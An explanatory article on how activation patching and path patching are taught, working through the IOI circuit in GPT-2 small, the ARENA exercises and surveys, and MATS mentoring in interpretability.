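# How Training Programs and University Courses Spread Activation and Path Patching

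## What are activation patching and path patching?

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network cause a particular behavior. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves some of the numbers it computes. The researcher then runs it on a second, slightly different input, overwrites the matching numbers with the saved ones, and checks whether the output changes. Path patching is a narrower version that changes only what one part of the network sends to one other part. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as the study of a network's inner computations in order to translate them into algorithms that people can understand.

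The methods come from research papers, but many newcomers first learn them in a training program, a fellowship or a university course. Some of the papers refer readers to these courses. For an introduction, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends the exercises from ARENA, a London bootcamp that puts its teaching material online for free.

### The parts of a transformer

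Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its result to each vector, so the vector at each token position is a running total of everything computed there so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

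Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to later ones, and MLPs, which process each position separately. A head takes queries, keys and values as inputs from the residual stream. How well the query at one position matches the keys at others determines how much attention the head gives to each of them, and the values supply the content it copies. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to be predicted as the next token.

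An activation is any value, or vector of values, that the network computes between its input and output, such as an attention head's output, an MLP's output, or the whole residual stream at one position.

The standard model to study is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The standard task comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues gave the model unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because "Mary" is the indirect object of the sentence. They chose it because it uses real language but a very short algorithm can solve it: list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

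Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. To find which parts of the model perform the task, they mainly used patching, and they identified a circuit of 26 heads.

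### Activation patching, step by step

The basic experiment takes three runs of the model.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original sentence, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a matched sentence in which the right answer is different. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" is enough: in "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", the answer is now "John". The researcher records the logit difference, still counted as "Mary" minus "John".
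3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted sentence again, except that the researcher overwrites one activation, say the output of a single head, with its value from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual, and the researcher records the new logit difference.

The two sentences need the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. The researcher repeats the third step for every component of interest and usually plots the results as a grid, with layers on one axis and heads on the other.

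Raw logit differences are hard to compare between prompts, so Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, rescale them, as Wang and colleagues had done:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, so the model gives "Mary" about 20 times the probability of "John". In the corrupted run it is −1, so "John" is more likely. Restoring one head to its clean value raises the difference to 2. The effect of this patch is (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.75, meaning that it recovers three quarters of the gap between the two runs. An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean behavior. The effect can also be negative, because some heads push against the right answer. Results from single sentences are noisy, so researchers average over many pairs.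 Zhang and Nanda used 500 prompts in their IOI experiments.

What a result is about depends on the corrupted prompt. Patching can only pick up components that handle whatever differs between the two sentences. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence locates the parts of the model that track its language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark. They list several ways to corrupt an IOI sentence too. Adapted to the example above, where the clean order of names is Mary, John, John, four of them look like this:

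| Names in the corrupted prompt | Right answer | What patching then traces |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, Mary | John | Which name is the indirect object, and where it stands |
| John, Mary, Mary | John | Which name is the indirect object, with its place unchanged |
| Mary, John, Alice | No single one | Whether any name is repeated at all |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | No single one | Everything that depends on the names |

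The procedure above, called denoising, copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the behavior. Noising is the reverse. The researcher copies corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether a component is necessary. On the same scale, the score in a noising run starts at 1 and falls as the behavior breaks.

Noising and denoising can find different components, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy circuit. If component C needs input from both A and B, noising either one breaks the behavior, so noising finds both. Denoising only one of them does not restore the behavior, because the other is still corrupted. If either input is enough for C, denoising finds both A and B, and noising finds neither. Real models contain both arrangements, since a later head may depend on an earlier one, and a backup head may take over when the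 usual one fails.

### How patching differs from ablation and linear probes

Ablation is an older and blunter way to intervene on a network. In zero ablation, the researcher sets a component's output to zero and observes how the model's behavior changes. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the model may rely on a component's average output as a constant. Mean ablation addresses this by replacing the output with its average over a set of inputs, which removes whatever varies across those inputs and keeps whatever is constant. Wang and colleagues used it to "knock out" attention heads, averaging over sentences with three unrelated names.

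Patching gives more control than zeroing. A head may carry the language of the sentence, its grammar and the names, and zeroing it removes all three, while patching from a well-matched prompt changes only the names. Patching also keeps the model closer to states it reaches on ordinary text, which Heimersheim and Nanda count as a secondary advantage. Patching and ablation do overlap, however. Noising is also called "resample ablation", and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, treat zero ablation as a special case of replacing activations with values from some baseline.

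A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some property, such as the grammatical number of a noun, from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present. Unlike patching, however, probing changes nothing in the model, so it can't show whether the model uses that information. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows this formally with a small network in which a probe finds information that, by design, has no influence on the output.

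Probing a model and swapping its activations can give very different evidence. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, studied BERT, an earlier Google language model, on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "pugs" and "dogs". To judge whether one sentence follows from the other, a system needs to know which word is more general and whether the sentence contains a negation. Probes recovered the first piece of information with high accuracy at 34 of the 36 places the researchers tested. The researchers then picked the most promising place and swapped activations there between every pair of examples, about 7 million swaps in all. On several subsets of the data, the largest containing 98 examples, the model behaved as it would if it used the information there. That is far more than chance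 would produce, but it is a much more limited finding than recovering the information at nearly every place. The researchers ran the full swapping experiment at only one place, so the model may also use the information elsewhere.

### Path patching

If patching head A restores most of the logit difference, head A might be writing "Mary" more or less directly into the output, or it might be passing a signal to a later head B that writes it. Activation patching gives the same number in both cases, because every component after A receives the change.

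Path patching separates the two. The researcher picks a sender, which is a head, and a receiver, which is either the final output or one of the inputs (query, key or value) of a later head. The algorithm of Wang and colleagues uses noising and takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save those as well.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's output replaced by its corrupted value and all other heads held at their clean values. Save the input that the receiver would get under these conditions.
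4. Run the clean prompt once more with nothing held in place, and overwrite only the receiver's input with the value saved in step 3. Everything after the receiver recomputes as normal. Compare the logit difference with that of the clean run.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 3 prevents the sender from affecting the receiver through a third head. If the logit difference still drops in step 4, the sender's direct effect on that receiver matters. Wang and colleagues let the MLPs recompute in step 3, so a signal that travels from one head to another through an MLP also counts as direct. They were studying attention heads and left the MLPs for later work.

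Their corrupted prompts replaced the names with three random ones, and they averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of sentences. They started with the output as the receiver and looked for the heads that affected it directly. They then repeated the search with those heads as the receivers, working backward through the model.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the idea from one sender and its receivers to any set of paths. Their simplest example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the residual stream:

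G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each route from input to output: through both layers, through f₁ only, through f₀ only, and straight past both. Giving each appearance its own label turns the routes into separate inputs:

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

To test the claim that f₁ does not use what f₀ computes, the researcher feeds a different input into x₃ and leaves the other three alone. If the claim is right, the output should not change.

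Path patching can test a hypothesis that the researcher has written down beforehand. The researcher lists the paths that supposedly matter, patches all the others, and measures how much the output changes on average. The proportion explained is 1 minus the ratio of this change to the average change when every path is patched.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test a well-known account of induction heads, which are heads that continue a repeated sequence. For example, after "Nathan" has appeared once, a new "N" leads the model to predict "athan". In a small two-layer model, the paths named by the minimal account explained only 28.2% of the behavior, on a scale where 0% is as inaccurate as assuming that the induction heads do not matter. Adding a group of paths that the account had left out raised the figure to 48.6%. The account was not wrong, but it was much less complete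 than its simplicity suggested.

### What it costs

Activation patching on every attention head in GPT-2 small, one at a time, requires 144 patched runs for each pair of prompts, plus the clean and corrupted runs.

Path patching tests pairs of heads in which the sender is in an earlier layer than the receiver. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 66 such pairs of layers, each with 144 pairs of heads, for a total of 9,504 sender–receiver pairs. Patching the receiver's query, key and value inputs separately raises this to 28,512. Each case needs at least its own final run. Researchers should also average over pairs of prompts. With 200 prompt pairs, activation patching takes 28,800 patched runs, while path patching takes about 1.9 million, or 5.7 million with separate inputs. This is one reason to work backward from the output, as Wang and colleagues did, and test only the receivers already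 found to matter.

The count grows quickly in models larger than GPT-2 small. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, which is too many to patch one at a time.

### Attribution patching

The usual way around the cost is attribution patching, which estimates all the patching results at once. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced it in a write-up of a project begun at the AI company Anthropic, and gave much of the credit to the interpretability team there. It relies on gradients, which training software already computes. The gradient of the logit difference with respect to an activation gives the rate at which the logit difference would change if the activation moved by a tiny amount. Attribution patching multiplies that rate by the distance the activation would actually move:

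estimated change = (a_corrupted − a_clean) · ∂m/∂a

Here a is the activation, m is the measure of behavior (such as the logit difference), and the gradient ∂m/∂a comes from the clean run. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, so it treats the rest of the network as linear.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (1.0, 0.5) in the clean run and (0.4, 0.9) in the corrupted run, and the gradient of the logit difference with respect to it is (2, −1). Noising would change the activation by (−0.6, 0.4), so the estimated change in the logit difference is (2)(−0.6) + (−1)(0.4) = −1.6.

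For one pair of prompts, two forward passes and one backward pass (which computes the gradients) provide this estimate for every component in the model. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used the same method to estimate the importance of every edge, or connection between components, and pruned the least important ones. Averaged over their tasks, this recovered circuits better than the existing automated methods, including those that ran real patching experiments.

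However, the linear approximation is sometimes inaccurate. Kramár and colleagues found two situations in which attribution patching misses important components. In the first, a head's attention is already close to its maximum in the clean run. Small changes then barely affect it, so the gradient is near zero even though the full swap would make a large difference. In the second, a component's direct and indirect effects have opposite signs and nearly cancel, so a small error in estimating one of them can reduce the estimated total to near zero. For the first problem, they recompute the attention step exactly and approximate only what comes after it. For the second, they repeat the backward pass with one layer's contribution removed each time, which requires one extra backward pass per layer. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) offers a diagnosis of such errors and a second-order correction.

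Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking all components by their attribution patching estimates, then running true activation patching on those at the top of the list. This removes false positives with little compute. It helps less with components that the estimates wrongly ranked near the bottom, so the researchers also propose a statistical check that patches random groups of the remaining components together.

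### Where the methods and their names come from

Activation patching has at least four other names in the literature, mostly because several groups arrived at it from different directions.

The oldest source of these methods is causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates direct from indirect effects. In a standard example, a drug acts on a disease directly but also causes headaches, and the aspirin patients take for them affects the disease too. The aspirin is a mediator. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated the neurons and attention heads of GPT-2 as mediators in a study of gender bias. Given "The nurse said that", the model put the probability of "she" at 22.4% and of "he" at 3.1%. With "man" in place of "nurse", the figures were 2.4% and 31.5%. To measure the indirect effect of a neuron, they kept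 the word "nurse" but set the neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man". This is activation patching, although the paper did not use that term. In a related test with pronouns, intervening on just 10 of GPT-2 small's heads matched the effect of intervening on all 144. They also pointed out that a researcher can run the same sentence through a model as often as necessary, whereas a doctor cannot observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

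Geiger, Richardson and Potts introduced their swaps the same year and called them interchange interventions. They started with a stated algorithm and asked whether some activation plays the role of one of its variables. Geiger, Lu and colleagues then connected the method to causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes what a network computes. Researchers in that area still usually use the term "interchange intervention."

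In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) called their version of activation patching causal tracing. It is a form of denoising that corrupts the input with random noise instead of using a second sentence. Other researchers have since used the name for denoising in general, and Heimersheim and Nanda advise against using the term, to avoid confusion.

Wang and colleagues coined the term "path patching" and presented the technique as a generalization of Vig and colleagues' mediation analysis. Meng and colleagues had already used the underlying idea when they froze a model's MLPs to isolate the effects that bypass them, citing the computer scientist Judea Pearl's concept of a path-specific effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that their general version of path patching is exactly Pearl's quantity, computed in a network with no randomness.

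Kowalska and Kwaśnicka trace part of this duplication to how the field developed. Much early work in mechanistic interpretability appeared on blogs and forums, separate from the work of academic language-processing researchers who were studying the same kinds of model. When the two groups met, some of the academics complained that the newcomers were rediscovering existing methods.

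## How did patching become a standard exercise, and what does a student do in it?

ARENA's students learn patching by reproducing a single paper, the IOI study that Wang and colleagues published in November 2022. A demonstration notebook (a document that mixes explanation with runnable code) appeared after the paper and before the course, and it reaches much of the same result with quicker methods. The exercises start with the notebook's version of the analysis and work up to the paper's.

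### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output with path patching. In the first round, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference. (Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.) These three heads attend strongly to "Mary", and the researchers suspected that they copy whatever name they attend to. To check, they took the model's early representation of a name and passed it through each head's weights as if the head attended to nothing else. The name was among the top five resulting predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. They called the three heads name movers. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, instead lower the score of the name they attend to.

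The researchers next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". They used path patching into the name movers' queries and identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They then used path patching into the values of these four heads and found heads that act at the second "John", the first point in the sentence where the model can detect that a name has been repeated.

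The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" from the last word and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Do the same with the opposite sign, lowering the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | Eight heads | Take over when the name movers are missing |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry information about the repeated name to the last word, which reduces the name movers' attention to it |
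| Duplicate token heads | 3.0 and others | At the second "John", attend to the first |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 6.9 and others | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first |
| Previous token heads | 4.11 and one other | Mark the word after the first "John", so that the induction heads can find it |

The researchers found the backup heads unexpectedly when they knocked out all three name movers at once to check that they had missed no copies. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. The researchers guessed that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, had trained the model to work with missing parts.

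### Three tests of a circuit

The researchers then set three tests for their result, all using F(C), the average logit difference when the output of every head outside a circuit C is replaced by its mean. M stands for the full model.

The first test is faithfulness, which requires the circuit alone to do about as well as the whole model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. The full model scored 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance.

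A circuit can be faithful and still leave out half the story. Suppose a model contains two copies of the same mechanism, and either copy is enough. A circuit with one copy passes the first test perfectly. If the researcher now removes that copy from both the circuit and the model, the circuit collapses while the model carries on with the other copy. Completeness rules this out. For every set K of heads in the circuit, removing K should leave the circuit and the model at about the same level:

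|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small.

The third test, minimality, guards against padding. For each head v there should be some set K such that removing v as well as K makes a real difference:

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| should be large.

Every head in the IOI circuit changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference, so the circuit passed on minimality, though some heads contributed very little. The completeness result was mixed. The circuit did well when the researchers chose K at random or removed a whole class of heads. But 26 heads can form about 67 million sets, and when the researchers built sets one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret them.

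They also tested a simpler circuit with half as many heads and no negative or backup name movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. Faithfulness alone is therefore not enough to distinguish a thorough account from a partial one. Random knockouts showed that the simpler circuit was less complete, although the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

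Wang and colleagues also tested a prediction based on the circuit. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. When they added "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the story, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. They acknowledged that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

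### From the paper to a notebook

Soon after the paper came out, Nanda discussed it with three of its authors in the video *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild* and told viewers how to try this kind of work themselves. He pointed them to his software library, EasyTransformer (now TransformerLens), which lets researchers read and change activations inside a language model. He also recommended his own notebook as an example to follow when first looking at any similar task, and suggested tasks such as three-letter acronyms and verb conjugation.

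That notebook is now TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*. Nanda writes in it that he is skimping on rigor to find suggestive evidence for the circuit quickly. He studies eight sentences and keeps the code simple and generic so that readers can paste it into their own projects. He uses activation patching and direct logit attribution, which needs less compute, but not path patching or the paper's three tests. Nanda acknowledges that activation patching identifies the parts of a circuit but not how they connect.

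The notebook also credits the 2022 ROME paper with introducing activation patching, under the name causal tracing. This is slightly inaccurate, because Vig and colleagues had made the same kind of intervention two years earlier.

### From MLAB to ARENA

ARENA's curriculum grew partly out of the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) at Redwood Research, the AI safety organization where most of the IOI paper's authors worked. Redwood ran MLAB in January and August 2022 and then had no plans to repeat it. The first run had 28 participants, and the organizers expected room for about 40 in the second, according to Redwood's *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for alignment bootcamp*.

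*How ARENA course material gets made* describes how ARENA's IOI exercises came about. Its author, who wrote the exercises, first learned about IOI from a talk at the second MLAB, about three months before the IOI paper appeared, and explained it to students at an MLAB spin-off in Boston in early 2023. By the middle of that year ARENA was on its second run, with an eight-day chapter on transformers and interpretability. O'Rourke and McDougall, reporting on that run, say much of its interpretability work came from Nanda's free material. They also thought that interpretability took up too much of the program, and that it was popular with new researchers partly because there was so much teaching material like their own.

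The same few people have stayed involved. The three speakers for ARENA's interpretability week in January 2026 were Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the IOI paper; Neel Nanda, who wrote the notebook; and Callum McDougall, who founded ARENA. All three worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind.

Few people attend ARENA in person. Its fourth run had 33 participants, and the next four had between 26 and 29 each, for a total of 143 people across the five. The online material reaches more people. In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall counted over 300 members in the Slack group for those studying it, and another program, ML4Good, had asked to use parts of it.

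### How the exercises were chosen and built

*How ARENA course material gets made* describes reproducing a result and then turning the code into exercises. For IOI this meant starting from Nanda's notebook and then replicating the paper directly. Most of the new programming went into different versions of path patching. A rough but working replication took one intense weekend.

To turn the replication into a lesson, the author splits the code into short functions and picks out pieces that each test one idea. Students get explanations, helper functions and heavily annotated solutions, and they write the key functions themselves. Anything that held the author up during the replication is likely to become a hint. Each section opens with learning objectives and should end in a plot or language model output, because the author finds that more satisfying for students than only passing a test.

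The author looks for topics that are active areas of research, teach theory and coding together, and don't need much computing power. IOI fits well, since GPT-2 small runs on modest hardware. The author decided against "causal tracing" because it was no longer very active and not very satisfying to implement, since the work is mostly carefully following an exact algorithm. The author adds that the obvious model to use would be a bracket classifier that Redwood had already studied, which suggests that the author may have meant causal scrubbing, Redwood's procedure for testing a complete written hypothesis about a circuit, rather than the causal tracing of the ROME paper. If so, ARENA passed over one of the more rigorous methods available partly because students wouldn't find it very satisfying to implement.

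### Working through the notebook

The five main sections of ARENA's IOI notebook are setup, logit attribution, activation patching, path patching and full replication, according to arena-in-12-weeks' *The IOI circuit & activation patching*, an anonymous and unofficial study guide. A bonus section deals with oddities such as the negative and backup heads. The first three sections cover the same ground as Nanda's demonstration, so the demonstration's code and numbers show what students are working toward.

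The student first builds matched sentences and a measure of success. The demonstration has four templates, such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, … gave the bag to", and fills the gap with each name in turn, which makes eight sentences. Every name is a single token, and all the sentences are the same length. A function of a few lines then subtracts the wrong name's logit from the right name's at the last position of each sentence. GPT-2 small's logit difference averages 3.55, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. Individual sentences range from 1.72 to 5.77.

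Each sentence's twin serves as its corrupted version. The corrupted average is −3.55 because it comes from the same eight sentences with the answers swapped. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, a patch that leaves the model undecided between the two names scores 0.5. The model's last step adds about 1 to the logit of "John" relative to "Mary" whatever the sentence, but pairing cancels this bias because each name is the right answer once in each pair. arena-in-12-weeks warns that most bugs at this stage come from mixing up the clean and corrupted variables.

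**Direct logit attribution.** Next, students look at which parts of the model write the answer. Because the residual stream is a running sum, and the step from the final vector to the logits is close to linear, the logit difference splits into one contribution per component:

logit difference ≈ Σ (output of component · (u_Mary − u_John)) / s

Here u_Mary and u_John are the vectors that the model uses to turn its final state into a score for each name, and s is a scaling factor that it applies just before this step. The demonstration checks the code by applying the calculation to the whole final vector, which returns the 3.55 measured earlier, as it should.

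The TransformerLens demonstration first applies this to the running total after each layer. The score stays near zero until layer 7, gets almost all of its value from the attention heads in layer 9, and then falls. Splitting the layers into heads shows that heads 9.6 and 9.9 raise the score strongly, while 10.7 and 11.10 lower it. These are four of the five heads that Wang and colleagues found with path patching at the same stage of their search.

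Direct logit attribution involves no intervention. It measures only what a component writes directly to the output, so a head in layer 7 that passes a crucial signal to a name mover head looks unimportant. The next section is meant to find such heads.

Patching by layer and position relies on a short function that takes an activation from the corrupted run, replaces the vector at one token position with the saved vector from the clean run, and returns the result. TransformerLens lets the student attach this function to any point in the model. A loop then applies it to each of the 15 token positions at the start of each of the 12 layers, for a total of 180 patched runs, and plots the effects as a heatmap.

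Students can check their work against one cell of the heatmap. Patching the second name at the start of the model turns the corrupted sentence into the clean one, so that cell has to score 1. In the rest of the early layers, only patches at the second name restore the right answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the last word. The other positions hardly matter at any layer.

The demonstration then repeats the sweep for the outputs of the attention layers and the MLPs. Attention matters at the second name in early layers and at the last word in later ones. The MLPs matter little, except for the first, and Nanda thinks that exception is misleading. In GPT-2 small, later layers seem to get a word's identity largely from the first MLP's output, so that MLP probably matters for almost any task.

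Next, the student replaces one head's output at a time, across all positions. Besides the name movers, this reveals two groups of heads that direct logit attribution missed: 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 in the middle of the model, and 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9 in earlier layers.

A head can matter because of where it attends or because of the information it reads there. The demonstration separates the two by patching only the attention pattern or only the values. The values matter for the middle heads, which attend to the second name in both runs but read different information there. The attention pattern matters for the early and late heads, which makes sense for heads that find an earlier copy of a name or choose between two names. These results suggest the paper's account of the circuit, in which early heads detect the repetition, middle heads carry that information to the last word, and late heads use it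 to choose a name.

When a name appears for the second time, head 3.0 attends to its first appearance, as expected, but heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the word after that first appearance. The demonstration confirms that these two are induction heads by running the model on random tokens repeated once and measuring where each head attends. By this point Nanda has recovered the main groups of heads but not the complete circuit. He finds the backup name movers, for example, only when he looks for them separately.

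From path patching onward, the material comes from the paper. The exercises' author found that the technique had many variants, some quite complicated, and so started with the simplest, which patches the path from one component to the final value of the residual stream. In the paper, this test identifies heads 9.6, 9.9, 10.0, 10.7 and 11.10. Most of the middle heads, which had large effects in the previous section, no longer stand out, because they act through the name movers, which path patching holds fixed. This shows the student that two heads with similar activation patching scores may have different functions.

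To recover the middle heads, students need a harder variant, in which the receiver is an input to another head instead of the model's output. Patching into the name movers' queries should identify heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, and patching into the values of those heads should identify the duplicate token and induction heads. The test also changes from denoising in the demonstration to noising in the paper, so scores from the two sections are not directly comparable.

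The last main section, on full replication, covers the circuit as a whole. In the replication behind it, the author combined the path patching code into one function that reproduces the paper's bar chart of the minimality test, which shows how much each head in the circuit contributes. The chart is a good target for an exercise because students can compare their own plot with the published one, but it covers a test that the circuit passed. The circuit's failure of the completeness test under a determined search is more troubling, but it is harder to turn into a plot that a student can match.

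### How far students get

The easier half of the notebook teaches activation patching and the harder half teaches path patching, so students who finish only the easier half don't learn path patching from it. There are no firm numbers on how many students stop there, but several facts suggest that many do.

Two versions of the anonymous study guide require activation patching but not path patching. The one that covers IOI in week 9 makes setup, logit attribution and activation patching the core work, with path patching and replication as extras. In arena-in-12-weeks' *Finding circuits in language models*, which covers IOI in week 5, the author has students skip the logit attribution exercises, complete activation patching, and stop before path patching. They hand in a heatmap, a result for the attention heads, and one reason their finding might not generalize. This shows how one planner would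 divide a student's time, but how many people follow the guide is unknown.

ARENA covers interpretability quickly. Its chapter on transformers and interpretability had eight days in 2023 but has had only five in each run since early 2025. After the September 2025 run, ARENA reported that 8 of 27 participants found the program too short, and some said interpretability deserved two weeks. The chapter still had five days in mid-2026, but its material had grown to eleven topics, including new work on linear probes and on attribution graphs, which map the estimated influences between features inside a model. According to *New ARENA material*, each of the new exercise sets takes one to two days.

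At the end of that run, ARENA reported that several participants found the interpretability week more intense than the others, and some said that they and others had covered only about half of the intended material. ARENA doesn't say how many participants said this or which half they covered. If they covered half of each day's notebook, they would have stopped somewhere around activation patching on the IOI day. If they covered half of the week's topics, a slow student might only just have reached IOI, which is fifth on ARENA's list. Either way, students are more likely to miss path patching than activation patching.

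### What ARENA's surveys measured

ARENA surveys its participants before the first day and again on the last day. Both times, they rate themselves on the same skills from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). The question closest to patching is about confidence in circuit identification. The table gives the average rating for that question before and after.

| Run | Dates | People | Circuit identification | Interpretability overall |
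|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 5.0 | April–May 2025 | 28 | 4.0 to 8.0 | 3.4 to 6.1 |
| ARENA 6.0 | September–October 2025 | 27 | 4.2 to 7.9 | 3.7 to 6.1 |
| ARENA 7.0 | January–February 2026 | 29 | 4.2 to 8.7 | 3.7 to 7.0 |
| ARENA 8.0 | May–June 2026 | 26 | 4.3 to 7.9 | 3.7 to 6.3 |

Four groups reported gains of 3.6 to 4.5 points, so the rise in confidence is not limited to one cohort. It is also consistently larger than the rise for interpretability as a whole. We would expect this if the week teaches people a specific procedure they feel able to repeat and also gives them a better sense of how much else there is to know. The difference between 8.7 in ARENA 7.0 and 7.9 in ARENA 8.0 means much less, because the groups are small and their backgrounds vary so much.

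After its spring 2025 run, ARENA concluded that the week had turned beginners into competent practitioners who could contribute to interpretability research, and it repeated the claim after the next two runs. The ratings can't establish this, because nobody tested whether participants could find the circuit behind an unfamiliar behavior or knew when to use path patching. Participants' confidence may also depend only loosely on how much of the material they covered. In ARENA 8.0, the average rating was 7.9, even though some people had done only half of it.

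Self-ratings also shift as people learn. Some ARENA 6.0 participants pointed out that they hadn't known at the start how much there was to learn, so their first ratings were too high and the measured gain was too small. The next two surveys therefore asked participants how accurate their first ratings had been. In ARENA 7.0, about equal numbers said too high, too low and about right. In ARENA 8.0, most thought their ratings had been accurate, a sizable minority thought they had been too low, and two people thought they had been too high. People evidently err in both directions, so there is no simple way to correct the ratings.

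The bigger gap is the lack of a comparison group. ARENA selects people who are already capable and motivated, and many of them would have learned some of this anyway. Participants in ARENA 8.0 estimated that they would have needed 2.4 weeks to learn the interpretability material to the same level alone, down from 3.2 weeks in the previous run. If the 2.4-week estimate is right, the course saved them about a week and a half. One participant said that ARENA's main benefit was the structure and motivation to learn the material at all, rather than faster learning, and an estimate of study time does not measure that.

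ARENA could test this more directly. It received 571 applications for its mid-2026 run and made 30 offers, so it could compare participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place by giving both groups the same unseen patching problem a few months later. O'Rourke and McDougall wanted measures other than self-reports in 2023, but ARENA's reports on the four runs in the table still rely mainly on surveys.

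## How do MATS fellows learn to use patching?

MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors for about three months of research. Each mentor chooses the methods, so whether a fellow learns patching depends largely on the mentor, whereas ARENA gives all its participants the same notebooks. MATS (2026) warns applicants that the program may not suit people who want a structured curriculum with clear assignments. The best-documented group is that of Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He sends beginners to ARENA for the basics and concentrates on teaching them how to do research.

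### How MATS works

MATS divides its fellows into streams, each with one or more mentors and its own research agenda. According to MATS, the summer 2026 program was the largest up to then, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Fellows do research full time for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley. They meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, write a research plan midway and present their results at the end. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS staff member who helps with planning and stalled projects. About three quarters of fellows then continue for another 6 to 12 months.

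Many MATS streams have little use for patching. In 2026, one studied when people can justifiably trust an AI system, and another built cybersecurity benchmarks. But interpretability has been a large part of the program. It featured in 52% of the final presentations in early 2024, and MATS then planned to reduce its dominance.

MATS has tried teaching all its fellows the same material, a broad introduction to AI safety, but many skipped it. In June 2023 the common course was Alignment 201, which had four discussion sessions. MATS's review of its summer 2023 program reports that about a quarter of fellows attended none and only about 15% attended all four. Many mentors had set their own reading lists, and some had told their fellows to treat Alignment 201 as a low priority. The next winter, MATS replaced the course with seven weekly discussions of questions such as how hard alignment is and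 which government measures would reduce risk. The median fellow went to four, and more than half wanted fewer discussions, according to MATS's review of its winter 2023–24 program. MATS decided to make future discussions opt-in.

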